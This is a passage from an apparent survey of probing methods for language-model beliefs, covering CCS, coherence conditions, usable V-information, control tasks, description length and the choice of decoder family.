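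These results have limits. In a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's stated opinion had little effect until the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. But they expect the problem to remain even with better methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Burns had suggested that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be far too many, including features for the views of political groups, cultures and famous people.

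### Later methods

Consistency may not be what makes CCS work. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the statements about cities using only the confidence term, accuracy was still 98%. With only the consistency term, it was 70% and did not improve when they prevented the degenerate solution by other means. Their explanation is that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because all its scores are then close to ½. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

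They replace both terms with a single aim, which is to find the direction θ of length one that makes the sum over all pairs of

(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

as negative as possible, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activations. A pair contributes most when its members lie far out on opposite sides. This problem has an exact solution, and it also yields a ranking of further directions. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top direction seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. This makes it easier to notice that a dataset contains several consistent features, but someone still has to decide which of them is truth.

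In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a coherent set of labels instead of using a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximization, prefers labels that the model can predict from all the other labels, and penalises contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. On a test of common misconceptions, it did as well as training on the correct labels. It also matched training on correct labels at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for human annotators. But when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. So the method recovers concepts that the model already associates with the task, and truth is only one of these. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a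 theoretical account of the method's success, in which coherence works like a prior learned from a great deal of pretraining data. It favours sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability.

The most thorough test so far is *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which used politicians' statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The task was to identify the factually correct statements, but nearly every method, including CCS, gave answers that agreed more with the political labels than with the accuracy labels. Most methods were also about as confident about political values as about sums. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed removing distracting features before running CCS, but Canavan and colleagues found that this did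 not change their conclusions. They did not test richer kinds of consistency than those CCS and similar methods use.

### The coherence condition

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for much more than CCS does. Their coherence condition has four parts:

- **Logic:** if the decoder attributes outright beliefs, those beliefs are consistent, or nearly so.
- **Probability:** if it attributes degrees of belief, they obey the probability axioms.
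- **Paraphrase:** sentences with the same meaning get the same verdict. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Richness:** a decoder that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" also works on the two joined by "and".

Suppose a probe gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.7 and "A and B" 0.4, and gives each negation the remainder. CCS would find nothing inconsistent. But by these numbers, A has a 0.2 probability of being false and B 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.5, and "A and B" should get at least 0.5. We can find this mistake without knowing whether A or B is true, so we can also test a network's coherence on questions whose answers we don't know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

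They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, decision theory and the philosophy of interpretation usually define degrees of belief over a whole system of propositions and require them to be coherent, and if beliefs are to explain a model's success, they should roughly fit our best account of rational belief. Second, a measurement should give the same result when we measure the same thing in two ways. Third, coherence lets us interpret the model as having roughly one view of the world. If it strongly believed that seven is larger than two but doubted that two is smaller than seven, we would not know what to say it believed.

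Researchers have begun to test probes for coherence beyond negation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's output for "The children are wet" changes after "Four children are playing in some water". Relevant sentences did change the output, but unrelated ones often did too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses supervised probes to estimate how well each belief holds up given any one of the other statements that the model does not disbelieve. Statements with the same decoded probability could differ in how well they held up, and the differences were similar across models.

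When a probe fails a coherence test, the problem may lie in either the probe or the network. Supervised probes had also failed on negated statements, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the outcome depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. A probe's incoherent results could therefore accurately reflect incoherence in the network.

### Rival contents

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a decoder could pass every coherence test and still not decode belief. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P sum to one. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent across negation as a probe for "true".

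Richness excludes some of these rivals, such as "most Westerners believe it". Suppose there are three Westerners, of whom the first two believe A and the last two believe B. A majority believes each claim, but only one person believes both, so a probe for majority opinion would violate the rules for "and". However, if each person's degrees of belief are coherent, their average is coherent too, so a probe for the average would pass all four parts of the condition.

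Truth in a fiction is similar. *The Lord of the Rings* does not settle whether Frodo has an even number of hairs, so neither answer is true in the story, and a probe for truth in the story would fail on that question. But we can imagine a world in which the story happens and every detail is settled. Truth in that world, or in any other fully specified world, obeys all of logic.

Requiring accuracy would exclude Frodo's world, since a decoder for that world would get too many facts wrong. But it does not exclude a world that matches ours on every question we can label and differs only on those we can't. Accuracy and coherence together therefore leave many candidate worlds.

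### Incoherent believers

Coherence may also not be necessary for belief, since people have beliefs that are not coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defends language models on this ground, noting that turning vague human beliefs into numbers or actions also gives results that violate the probability axioms. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and require only that a representation be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. They cite Davidson, who held that isolated states that fail to fit with one another would not be beliefs. Requiring some coherence is much easier to defend than requiring full coherence, but it leaves open how much is enough.

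A decoding definition with a probability threshold τ cannot require the beliefs it attributes to be perfectly consistent. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, a perfectly coherent probe gives "this ticket will lose" a probability of 0.9 for each ticket and "one ticket will win" a probability of 1. If τ is 0.8, the definition attributes eleven beliefs that cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Raising τ does not help, because the same problem arises with a larger lottery.

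Fragmented belief is a more serious objection. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this inconsistency to his beliefs being divided into separate fragments, each coherent and each guiding his actions in different situations. Such a person has beliefs but no single view of the world, so the third reason for the coherence condition does not apply to them.

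Language models may well be like this, since their output depends so much on the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model's coherence within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that different roles should agree. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise distinguishes coherence across independent chats from coherence within one chat, which is a weaker requirement. Most tests of probes apply the stronger requirement. Even CCS compares beliefs from two different occasions, because a statement and its negation go through the network as separate inputs.

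We could require coherence only within each fragment, provided something other than the verdicts determines the fragments. Otherwise the test would be empty, because any set of verdicts becomes coherent if we divide it finely enough. Roles and conversations are reasonable candidates because a researcher can specify them before seeing any results. The definition would then have to be of what a network believes in a role or a conversation, and might not determine what it believes overall.

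### Whether coherence norms apply

Calling a network incoherent may suggest that it ought to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) examines whether any such norm applies to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but no norms of rationality apply to a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is closer to the toaster in this respect. Beliefs are defective when they are false, but the internal states of such a model are defective only when they predict text badly. The text contradicts itself, so there is no reason to require a good model of it to be coherent. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But further training can reward truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues think the model's states may then be held to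 a standard of truth and become beliefs, to which coherence norms apply. They concede that human raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true. This again leaves a rival account of what the states represent, since "the raters would believe it" fits such training as well as "it is true" does.

Herrmann and Levinstein do not need a norm, because their condition concerns how coherent a representation is, not how coherent it should be. A model trained only on text could satisfy it. The disagreement matters more for decoding definitions in general. Hofweber and colleagues hold that training on true text can give a model beliefs if someone chose the text for its truth, but not if the text merely happened to be true. Suppose two developers trained networks identically on the same true text, but only one developer chose the text because it was true. The networks would have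 identical weights and activations, so every decoder would produce the same results for both, yet on this view only one of them might have beliefs.

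## Usable information and restricted decoders

Most of the probes so far have been linear. A more powerful decoder should be able to extract more of any information an activation contains about whether a statement is true, but information theory shows that without some restriction on decoders, every network would count as fully informed about every statement it reads.

### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activation. For a label Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

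H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measured in bits. If half the statements in a dataset are true, the entropy of the truth label is 1 bit. If 95% are true, it is only 0.29 bits, because guessing "true" is nearly always right. The conditional entropy H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation h. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that probing should aim to estimate the mutual information between Y and h. Nobody can compute H(Y | h) directly because it depends on unknown probabilities, but a probe's average cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y | h). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate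 probe they can build, however complex.

They also reject the worry that a probe may have learned the task itself. The imagined Othello probe, which computed the board from a record of the moves, would be a good probe by this standard. The moves determine the board, so an activation that records them contains all the information about the board.

The data processing inequality states that for any function c,

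I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; c(h)).

Processing can lose information about a label but cannot add any. An activation is a function of the sentence s, so it cannot carry more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, it cannot carry less either. In that case some function h⁻¹ turns each activation back into its sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

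I(Y; s) ≥ I(Y; h(s)) ≥ I(Y; h⁻¹(h(s))) = I(Y; s).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT and for grammatical labels such as parts of speech, but the argument works for any label. They concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

### Activations that identify their input

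Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that generate text from left to right, under standard conditions on initialisation and training.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. The network consists of smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and random weights have zero probability of falling in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues then construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, which shows that the function is not zero everywhere.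 They also show that gradient descent almost never moves the weights into the measure-zero set.

They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, although their algorithm needs the activations at every position in a layer. Computers round numbers, and severe rounding can make different activations identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full or 8-bit precision, but a modest number when activations are rounded to 4 bits.

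If V contains every function, a decoding definition implies that the network believes every true statement and disbelieves every false one. Whether "Paris is in France" is true depends only on what the sentence means and on the world, so the text of an unambiguous sentence determines its label. The activation identifies the text, so the best decoder works out which sentence the network read and outputs the correct label. Even a network with random weights would have these beliefs under the definition, because the theorem also applies before training. An honesty test that used this definition would count every false assertion as a lie, since no speaker could be mistaken. A similar theorem about unrestricted alignment maps creates a problem for causal abstraction.

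Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any, and urged others to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

### Predictive V-information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew a different lesson from the theorem, which was that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information at all. If a function gave every sentence its own serial number, the serial numbers would have exactly as much mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, but they would be far less useful.

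They used an alternative from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which counts only the information that a limited predictor can use. A predictive family V is a set of functions that take either an activation h or a blank input ∅ and output a probability distribution over the labels. Write f[h](y) for the probability that f gives to label y. Then

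H_V(Y) = the infimum, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y),

H_V(Y | h) = the infimum, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[h](y),

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

The infimum is the lowest value that members of V reach or approach. The first quantity, the V-entropy, is the best average loss without the activation, and the second is the best average loss with it. Their difference is the V-information.

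A predictive family V must satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any function in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a function that outputs P for every input, including the blank one. A predictor can therefore always ignore the activation.

The linear probes described earlier break this rule. Their formula, σ(w · h), gives a constant ½ when w is zero but can't give a constant 0.9. Suppose that 90% of statements are true and that the activation is symmetrical noise centred on zero. A predictor that sees only the blank input could output 0.9 every time, with an average loss of 0.47 bits. The probe can do no better than output ½ every time, with a loss of 1 bit. The V-information would then be −0.53 bits, as if seeing the activation had removed information. Adding a constant, as in σ(w · h + c), solves the problem.

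With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the activation and the label are independent. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. Adding functions to V never raises either V-entropy. If V can already output any constant probability, H_V(Y) already equals the ordinary entropy, so adding functions cannot lower the V-information.

### How computation creates usable information

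Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. According to Shannon's theory, the encrypted messages are as informative about the opponent's plans as the originals, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. But let V be a class of functions that can process ordinary language and cannot break codes. If X is an encrypted message, Y is a label such as its topic, and t is the decryption algorithm, then

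I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality fails for V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to this description, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable and so does not violate the inequality. The disagreement seems to be about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and nobody disputes that the corresponding claim about V-information is false.

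Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also hold that computation can create information, because they take information to depend on the observer's computing power. Their examples include AlphaZero, which reached superhuman skill at board games using only the rules and a short learning algorithm, with no human data. By classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, but they think these measures clearly fail to capture what it learned.

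The layers of a language model do work comparable to decryption. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in vision. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further. V-information can therefore increase as a network processes its input, while mutual information cannot.

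### The product of two signs

A small example shows how strongly usable information depends on V. Let an activation have two independent coordinates, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Let the label be y = ab, with 1 for true and −1 for false.

We can read this as a network partway through processing statements about cities. Suppose it has set a to 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and b to 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't, but has not yet combined a and b.

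| Statement | a | b | y = ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Half the statements are true, so without the activation the best average loss is 1 bit.

A linear predictor gives "true" the probability σ(z), where z = w₁a + w₂b + c. Its loss on a statement is log₂(1 + e^(−yz)). This function of yz is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average value of yz. Since a² = b² = 1,

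yz = ab(w₁a + w₂b + c) = w₁b + w₂a + c·ab.

Each of b, a and ab averages zero, so yz averages zero whatever the weights are. The average loss is therefore at least log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit, so linear predictors extract 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now let V also contain predictors that multiply the coordinates, with z = k·ab. Then yz = k for every statement, and the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). This is 0.45 bits for k = 1, 0.07 for k = 3 and 0.01 for k = 5, and it approaches zero as k grows. The larger family therefore extracts the full 1 bit of available information.

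With a linear V, a decoding definition gives every statement a probability of ½, so the network has no belief about any of them. With the larger V, the network counts as believing both true statements and disbelieving both false ones. Both verdicts are defensible, because the network has all the information needed to determine whether the statements are true but has not yet computed the answer. If a later layer stored ab in a separate coordinate, linear predictors would extract the full bit there. The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" showed that real networks sometimes store such combinations.

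### Estimating V-information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-information by training one predictor on the inputs and labels and another on blank inputs and the same labels. The second predictor can learn only how common each label is. The estimate is the second predictor's average loss minus the first's, both measured on new data from the same distribution.

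Overfitting affects this estimate more than it does accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for too long on a language-understanding task, the estimates hit their lowest point when accuracy had barely dropped. The models assigned less probability to the correct labels long before they began predicting wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error for a version of the estimate that fits and evaluates the predictors on the same N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is no more than

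4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

provided that every log-probability lies between −B and B. Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures roughly how well the family can fit random labels. With 10,000 examples, B = 5 bits and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.24 bits. That is a loose guarantee for a quantity that can't exceed 1 bit, although actual errors may be much smaller. A richer family usually has a larger R and needs more data.

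Training may also fail to find V's best predictor. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that there is no guarantee it will when the predictors are large language models. Linear probes are safer because their loss function has no suboptimal local minima.

Estimates of mutual information have the same weakness. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simple word vectors that ignore context, BERT appeared to carry less information about parts of speech in several of their eleven languages, including Basque, where the difference was −0.06 bits. By their theorem, BERT cannot carry less, so the negative differences must come from imperfect probes.

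### Conditional V-information

An activation may help predict a label only because it preserves something simpler, such as which words the sentence contains. Subtracting the score of a probe on that simpler baseline, B, is the obvious correction, but it can hide what the activation adds. In the two-sign example, suppose B supplies the sign a and the activation supplies only the sign b. Neither predicts the label on its own, so the difference between their scores is zero, even though together they determine the label.

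Hewitt and colleagues instead measure conditional V-information:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

One probe is trained on the baseline with zeros appended, and another on the baseline with the activation appended. The usable information the activation adds to the baseline is the first probe's loss minus the second's. In the example, this difference is 1 bit for a probe family that can multiply coordinates.

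They tested conditional probing on two older language models, using the models' initial word vectors as the baseline. In RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available from the word vectors faded, while the part that depends on context lasted much longer.

The same method could address the worry that a truth probe detects popular opinion, by using a record of what most people believe as the baseline. If most people are right about 90% of the statements in a balanced dataset, and wrong equally often about true and false ones, the baseline leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for the activation to reduce. But if most people are right about every statement, the baseline leaves none, and the activation scores zero even if the network tracks truth perfectly. The dataset therefore still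 needs statements that most people get wrong.

### Pointwise V-information

V-information is an average over a whole distribution, whereas a belief concerns a single proposition. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information for a single case:

PVI(h → y) = log₂ g′[h](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the best predictor with the activation and g is the best one without it. Averaging it over the distribution gives the V-information. If half the statements are true and g′ gives a true statement a probability of 0.9, its score is 0.85 bits. If g′ gives it 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits, so the activation has misled the predictor.

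They used the scores to find suspicious labels. In a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed", labeled ungrammatical, had one of the lowest scores. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences turned out to be mislabeled.

The score also depends on the distribution. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could appear in a restaurant review or a film review, and would probably score differently in a dataset of each. A definition of belief based on these scores would have the same problem, because adding other statements to the dataset could change whether the network counts as believing a given statement.

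### Belief as usable information

A V-information definition of belief could have two parts. A network believes p on input s, relative to V and D, if

- I_V(h → Y) is at least some minimum number of bits, and
- g\*(h(s)) ≥ τ, where g\* is the best decoder in V.

The first part of the definition replaces Harding's minimum standard for probes, which was based on their average loss. If 95% of statements are true, a probe that ignores the activation can have a loss of only 0.29 bits and might pass that standard. The activation could still have zero V-information, in which case the definition would attribute no beliefs.

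The second part is still necessary because an average cannot determine what the network believes about a particular statement. It also brings back the problem that no best linear decoder exists when a linear probe can separate the training data perfectly. V-information is well defined even in that case, because its definition uses only the infimum.

We might replace the second part with a minimum for PVI(h → true), the score a statement would get if its label were "true". When half the statements are true, this changes nothing, since a threshold of τ = 0.8 is equivalent to a minimum score of 0.68 bits. But when 90% are true, even a probability of 1 scores only 0.15 bits. Pointwise V-information measures how much the activation changes the prediction, so a statement that was already likely to be true gets a low score even if the network is confident in it.

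Baker and colleagues distinguish between carrying information, having it in a usable format and using it. They note that on the weakest notion of representation, any non-constant function of some data represents that data. This definition of belief requires only that the information be in a usable format, so a network could have beliefs that don't affect what it does.

### An activation that copies the sentence

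A network that only copies its input sentence has not begun to work out whether the sentence is true, so a good definition should not credit it with a belief about that. Suppose it reads sentences of the form "Paris is in France", where the city is Paris or Rome and the country is France or Italy. It encodes the city as a number a, which is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, and the country as a number b, which is 1 for France and −1 for Italy. The sentence is true exactly when ab = 1.

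If all four sentences are equally common, this is the two-sign example again. Linear predictors extract 0 bits, so with a linear V the network has no beliefs and passes the test. A family that can multiply coordinates extracts 1 bit, so with that family the network believes that Paris is in France. But the network has only recorded which words appeared, and the decoder learned from the labels which cities go with which countries.

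In the earlier version of the example, the network had already matched the cities with their countries and only had to apply the word "not". V-information is the same in both versions, even though the first network had done nearly all of the computation and the second had done none of it.

The two versions need very different decoders when there are more cities. With 1,000 cities and 100 countries, a decoder for the first network still needs only one multiplication. A copying network that uses one coordinate for each city and one for each country needs a decoder with a separate weight for each of the 100,000 pairs, which is in effect a table of which cities are in which countries. If the decoder family can multiply only one fixed pair of coordinates, V-information would therefore be high for the first network but not for the second. If the family can multiply every pair, V-information would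 be at its maximum for both, because it ignores how many examples a decoder needs to learn from. Testing the decoder on cities missing from its training data would reveal the copying, but V-information is defined by the best decoder for the whole distribution, which includes those cities.

A linear V can also fail the test. Suppose 80% of the sentences are about Paris, and half the sentences about each city name France. Then 80% of the sentences that name France are true, and the best linear predictor gives each of them a 0.8 probability of being true. It extracts 0.28 bits from the copy. If τ = 0.75 and the required minimum is at most 0.28 bits, the network counts as believing that Rome is in France.

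The form of the copy also affects what a linear probe can extract. If the network had a separate coordinate for each possible sentence, the probe could give each sentence its own weight and fit any labels. A linear probe can also usually fit any labels to ordinary activations when the distribution contains fewer distinct statements than the activation has dimensions. Even an untrained network might then appear to represent which statements are true.

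Conditional V-information deals with copying more directly. If we use the copied sentence as the baseline, a second copy adds nothing for either the linear family or the multiplying one. A network that computes ab still adds 1 bit for the linear family when the four sentences are equally common. But if the baseline had a separate coordinate for each sentence, a linear probe could extract everything from it, so no network would add anything.

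V must also be restricted when conditioning on the sentence. With unrestricted decoders, an activation adds no information beyond the sentence it came from, so every network would score zero and none would have beliefs. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property, and deliberately don't say which family is correct.

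## Choosing the family of decoders

A decoding definition needs a rule for choosing V, the family of decoders, because the same activation can count as a belief under one family and not under another. Researchers have proposed several rules, mostly in studies of grammar, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. These rules could also apply to probes for truth.

### Control tasks

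Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might memorise the label for each word instead of finding it in the activation. They therefore created control tasks, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

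They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

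Selectivity can detect a network that only copies its input, which V-information cannot always do. Suppose a decoder family can store a separate weight for every pair of city and country. We then assign each city to a random country and write new statements, half of them true under that assignment. If the activation just copies the sentence, the decoder learns the random assignment as easily as the real one, so its selectivity is about zero. If the activation records only whether the city is really in the country named, the decoder can't learn the random assignment, and its selectivity is high.

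But activations usually identify the whole sentence, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, so a network may compute whether a statement is true and still retain its exact words. The same decoder would then do well on both maps. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes that we cannot tell what a probe with low selectivity has exploited. High selectivity rules out memorisation, but a probe for popular opinion could be just as selective as a probe for truth.

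Pimentel and colleagues, who had argued for using the most accurate probe, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it only one tag, and the best model for the task is one that only memorises. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is less clear how to build controls for properties of whole sentences. If every test sentence is new and has its own random label, no probe can beat chance, so the control is useless.

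One solution is to assign random labels by some feature that many inputs share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on how far into the reasoning the activation occurs, so one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes' AUROC exceeded this second control's by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers who design such a control have to guess which features the probe might be relying on, such as the topic, the wording or what most people believe in the case of truth.

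### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a decoder needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a decoder first, and then whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions:

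total length = bits for the decoder − Σ log₂ g(correct label),

where g(correct label) is the probability that the decoder gives to the right answer. A large decoder may make the second part short but costs more to send.

Alice can also avoid sending a decoder by using the online code. She sends the first batch of labels directly, and both of them train the same decoder on it. She uses that decoder to compress the next batch, and so on. Suppose there are 1,000 statements. If a decoder trained on 100 labels assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for every later statement, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the decoder needs 500 labels to become that good, the total is about 576 bits, a difference that V-information doesn't measure.

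Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's task and a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, the probe was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%). But the real tags had a shorter description length, taking 163 kilobits to send while the random ones took 267. A method that removes unnecessary units left 33 and 49 in the probe's hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, the real tags always had the shorter description length, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

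The researchers also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. With one exception, both codes needed fewer bits for the trained network on all seven tasks. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the first code needed slightly more bits for the trained network's second layer than for the random network's (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code needed fewer (55 against 65).

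A more basic difficulty is that the length of a decoder depends on how Alice and Bob have agreed to describe decoders. If a table of cities and countries is first on their list, Alice can send it in one bit. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection in terms of prior probabilities, which anyone can choose to favour a particular probe. Description length is still useful for comparing two networks under the same code, but a definition of belief would require choosing both the code and a maximum length.

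### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Pimentel and colleagues propose reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of choosing one probe. They train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it summarises how accurate probes can be across levels of complexity.

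One study found that preferring simple probes can have absurd results. Its baseline gave each word its own code, with no information about context. On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, simple probes did better with these codes than with BERT's activations. The codes make it easy to identify the word, which is usually enough to determine its part of speech. In English, a table of each word's tags in the training data was 86% accurate. A simple probe can likewise score well on truth if the activation makes it easy to look up whole sentences.

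On a harder task, recovering the full grammatical tree of an English sentence, the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. In Marathi, it was 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. The results also depend on the measure of complexity, which might be the size of a probe's weights, the rank of its weight matrix or its ability to memorise shuffled labels. Even with a curve, a decoding definition must specify which decoder determines the network's belief, because a simple decoder may classify a statement as true while a more accurate, more complex one on the same curve classifies it as false.

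### What the later layers can compute

None of these criteria depends on what the network can do with its own activations. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the network that receives the activations. V then contains every function that part could compute with suitable weights.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another. Their probe had the same structure as a head, but they trained new weights for it to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that English sentences carry 31.2 bits of information about their trees, and the probe extracted 28.0 of these from BERT's best layer. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits and so underestimated how much information a head could use.

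Restricting V to decoders that the network's own architecture could implement makes the choice of V much less arbitrary, because the family then depends on the network and the layer instead of on the researcher's preferences. The restriction also justifies linear probes at the final layer, since a language model computes its next-token scores from that layer with a linear function.

The principle can still attribute too many beliefs. The many layers that follow an early layer of a large model could, with suitable weights, store which cities are in which countries. A network that had only copied "Paris is in France" would then count as believing it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently expressive component could extract all the relevant information. They also found that none of BERT's actual heads computed anything strongly resembling a grammatical tree, although a head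 with different weights could.

A stricter version would keep the network's actual weights. The remaining layers then compute a fixed function F, which turns the activation h into a later activation F(h), if we hold the other tokens' activations fixed. Only the final readout is left to choose. If it is linear, V contains the functions

g(h) = σ(w · F(h) + c),

and this is just linear probing at the later layer. The choice of V has become a choice of site and readout. We might use the network's own readout, its next-token probabilities, and count it as believing a statement when it answers "true". But then its answers would always match its beliefs, and it could never lie.

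Some probes are a compromise between free weights and fixed ones. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) makes a probe by switching off some of the network's own weights, and measures the probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. Belinkov reports that this gives a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than an ordinary nonlinear probe. The method gets much closer to what the network can already do, but the researcher's labels still determine which weights to switch off.

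### The case for linear decoders

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations, often along single directions. One argument for it is that each neuron and attention head begins by taking weighted sums of an activation, so a component can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step. Linear decoders also make it easier to find where a feature comes from, because an activation is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and a linear probe's score splits into one contribution from each. These reasons, along with their high selectivity on part-of-speech tags, make linear decoders look like the best default.

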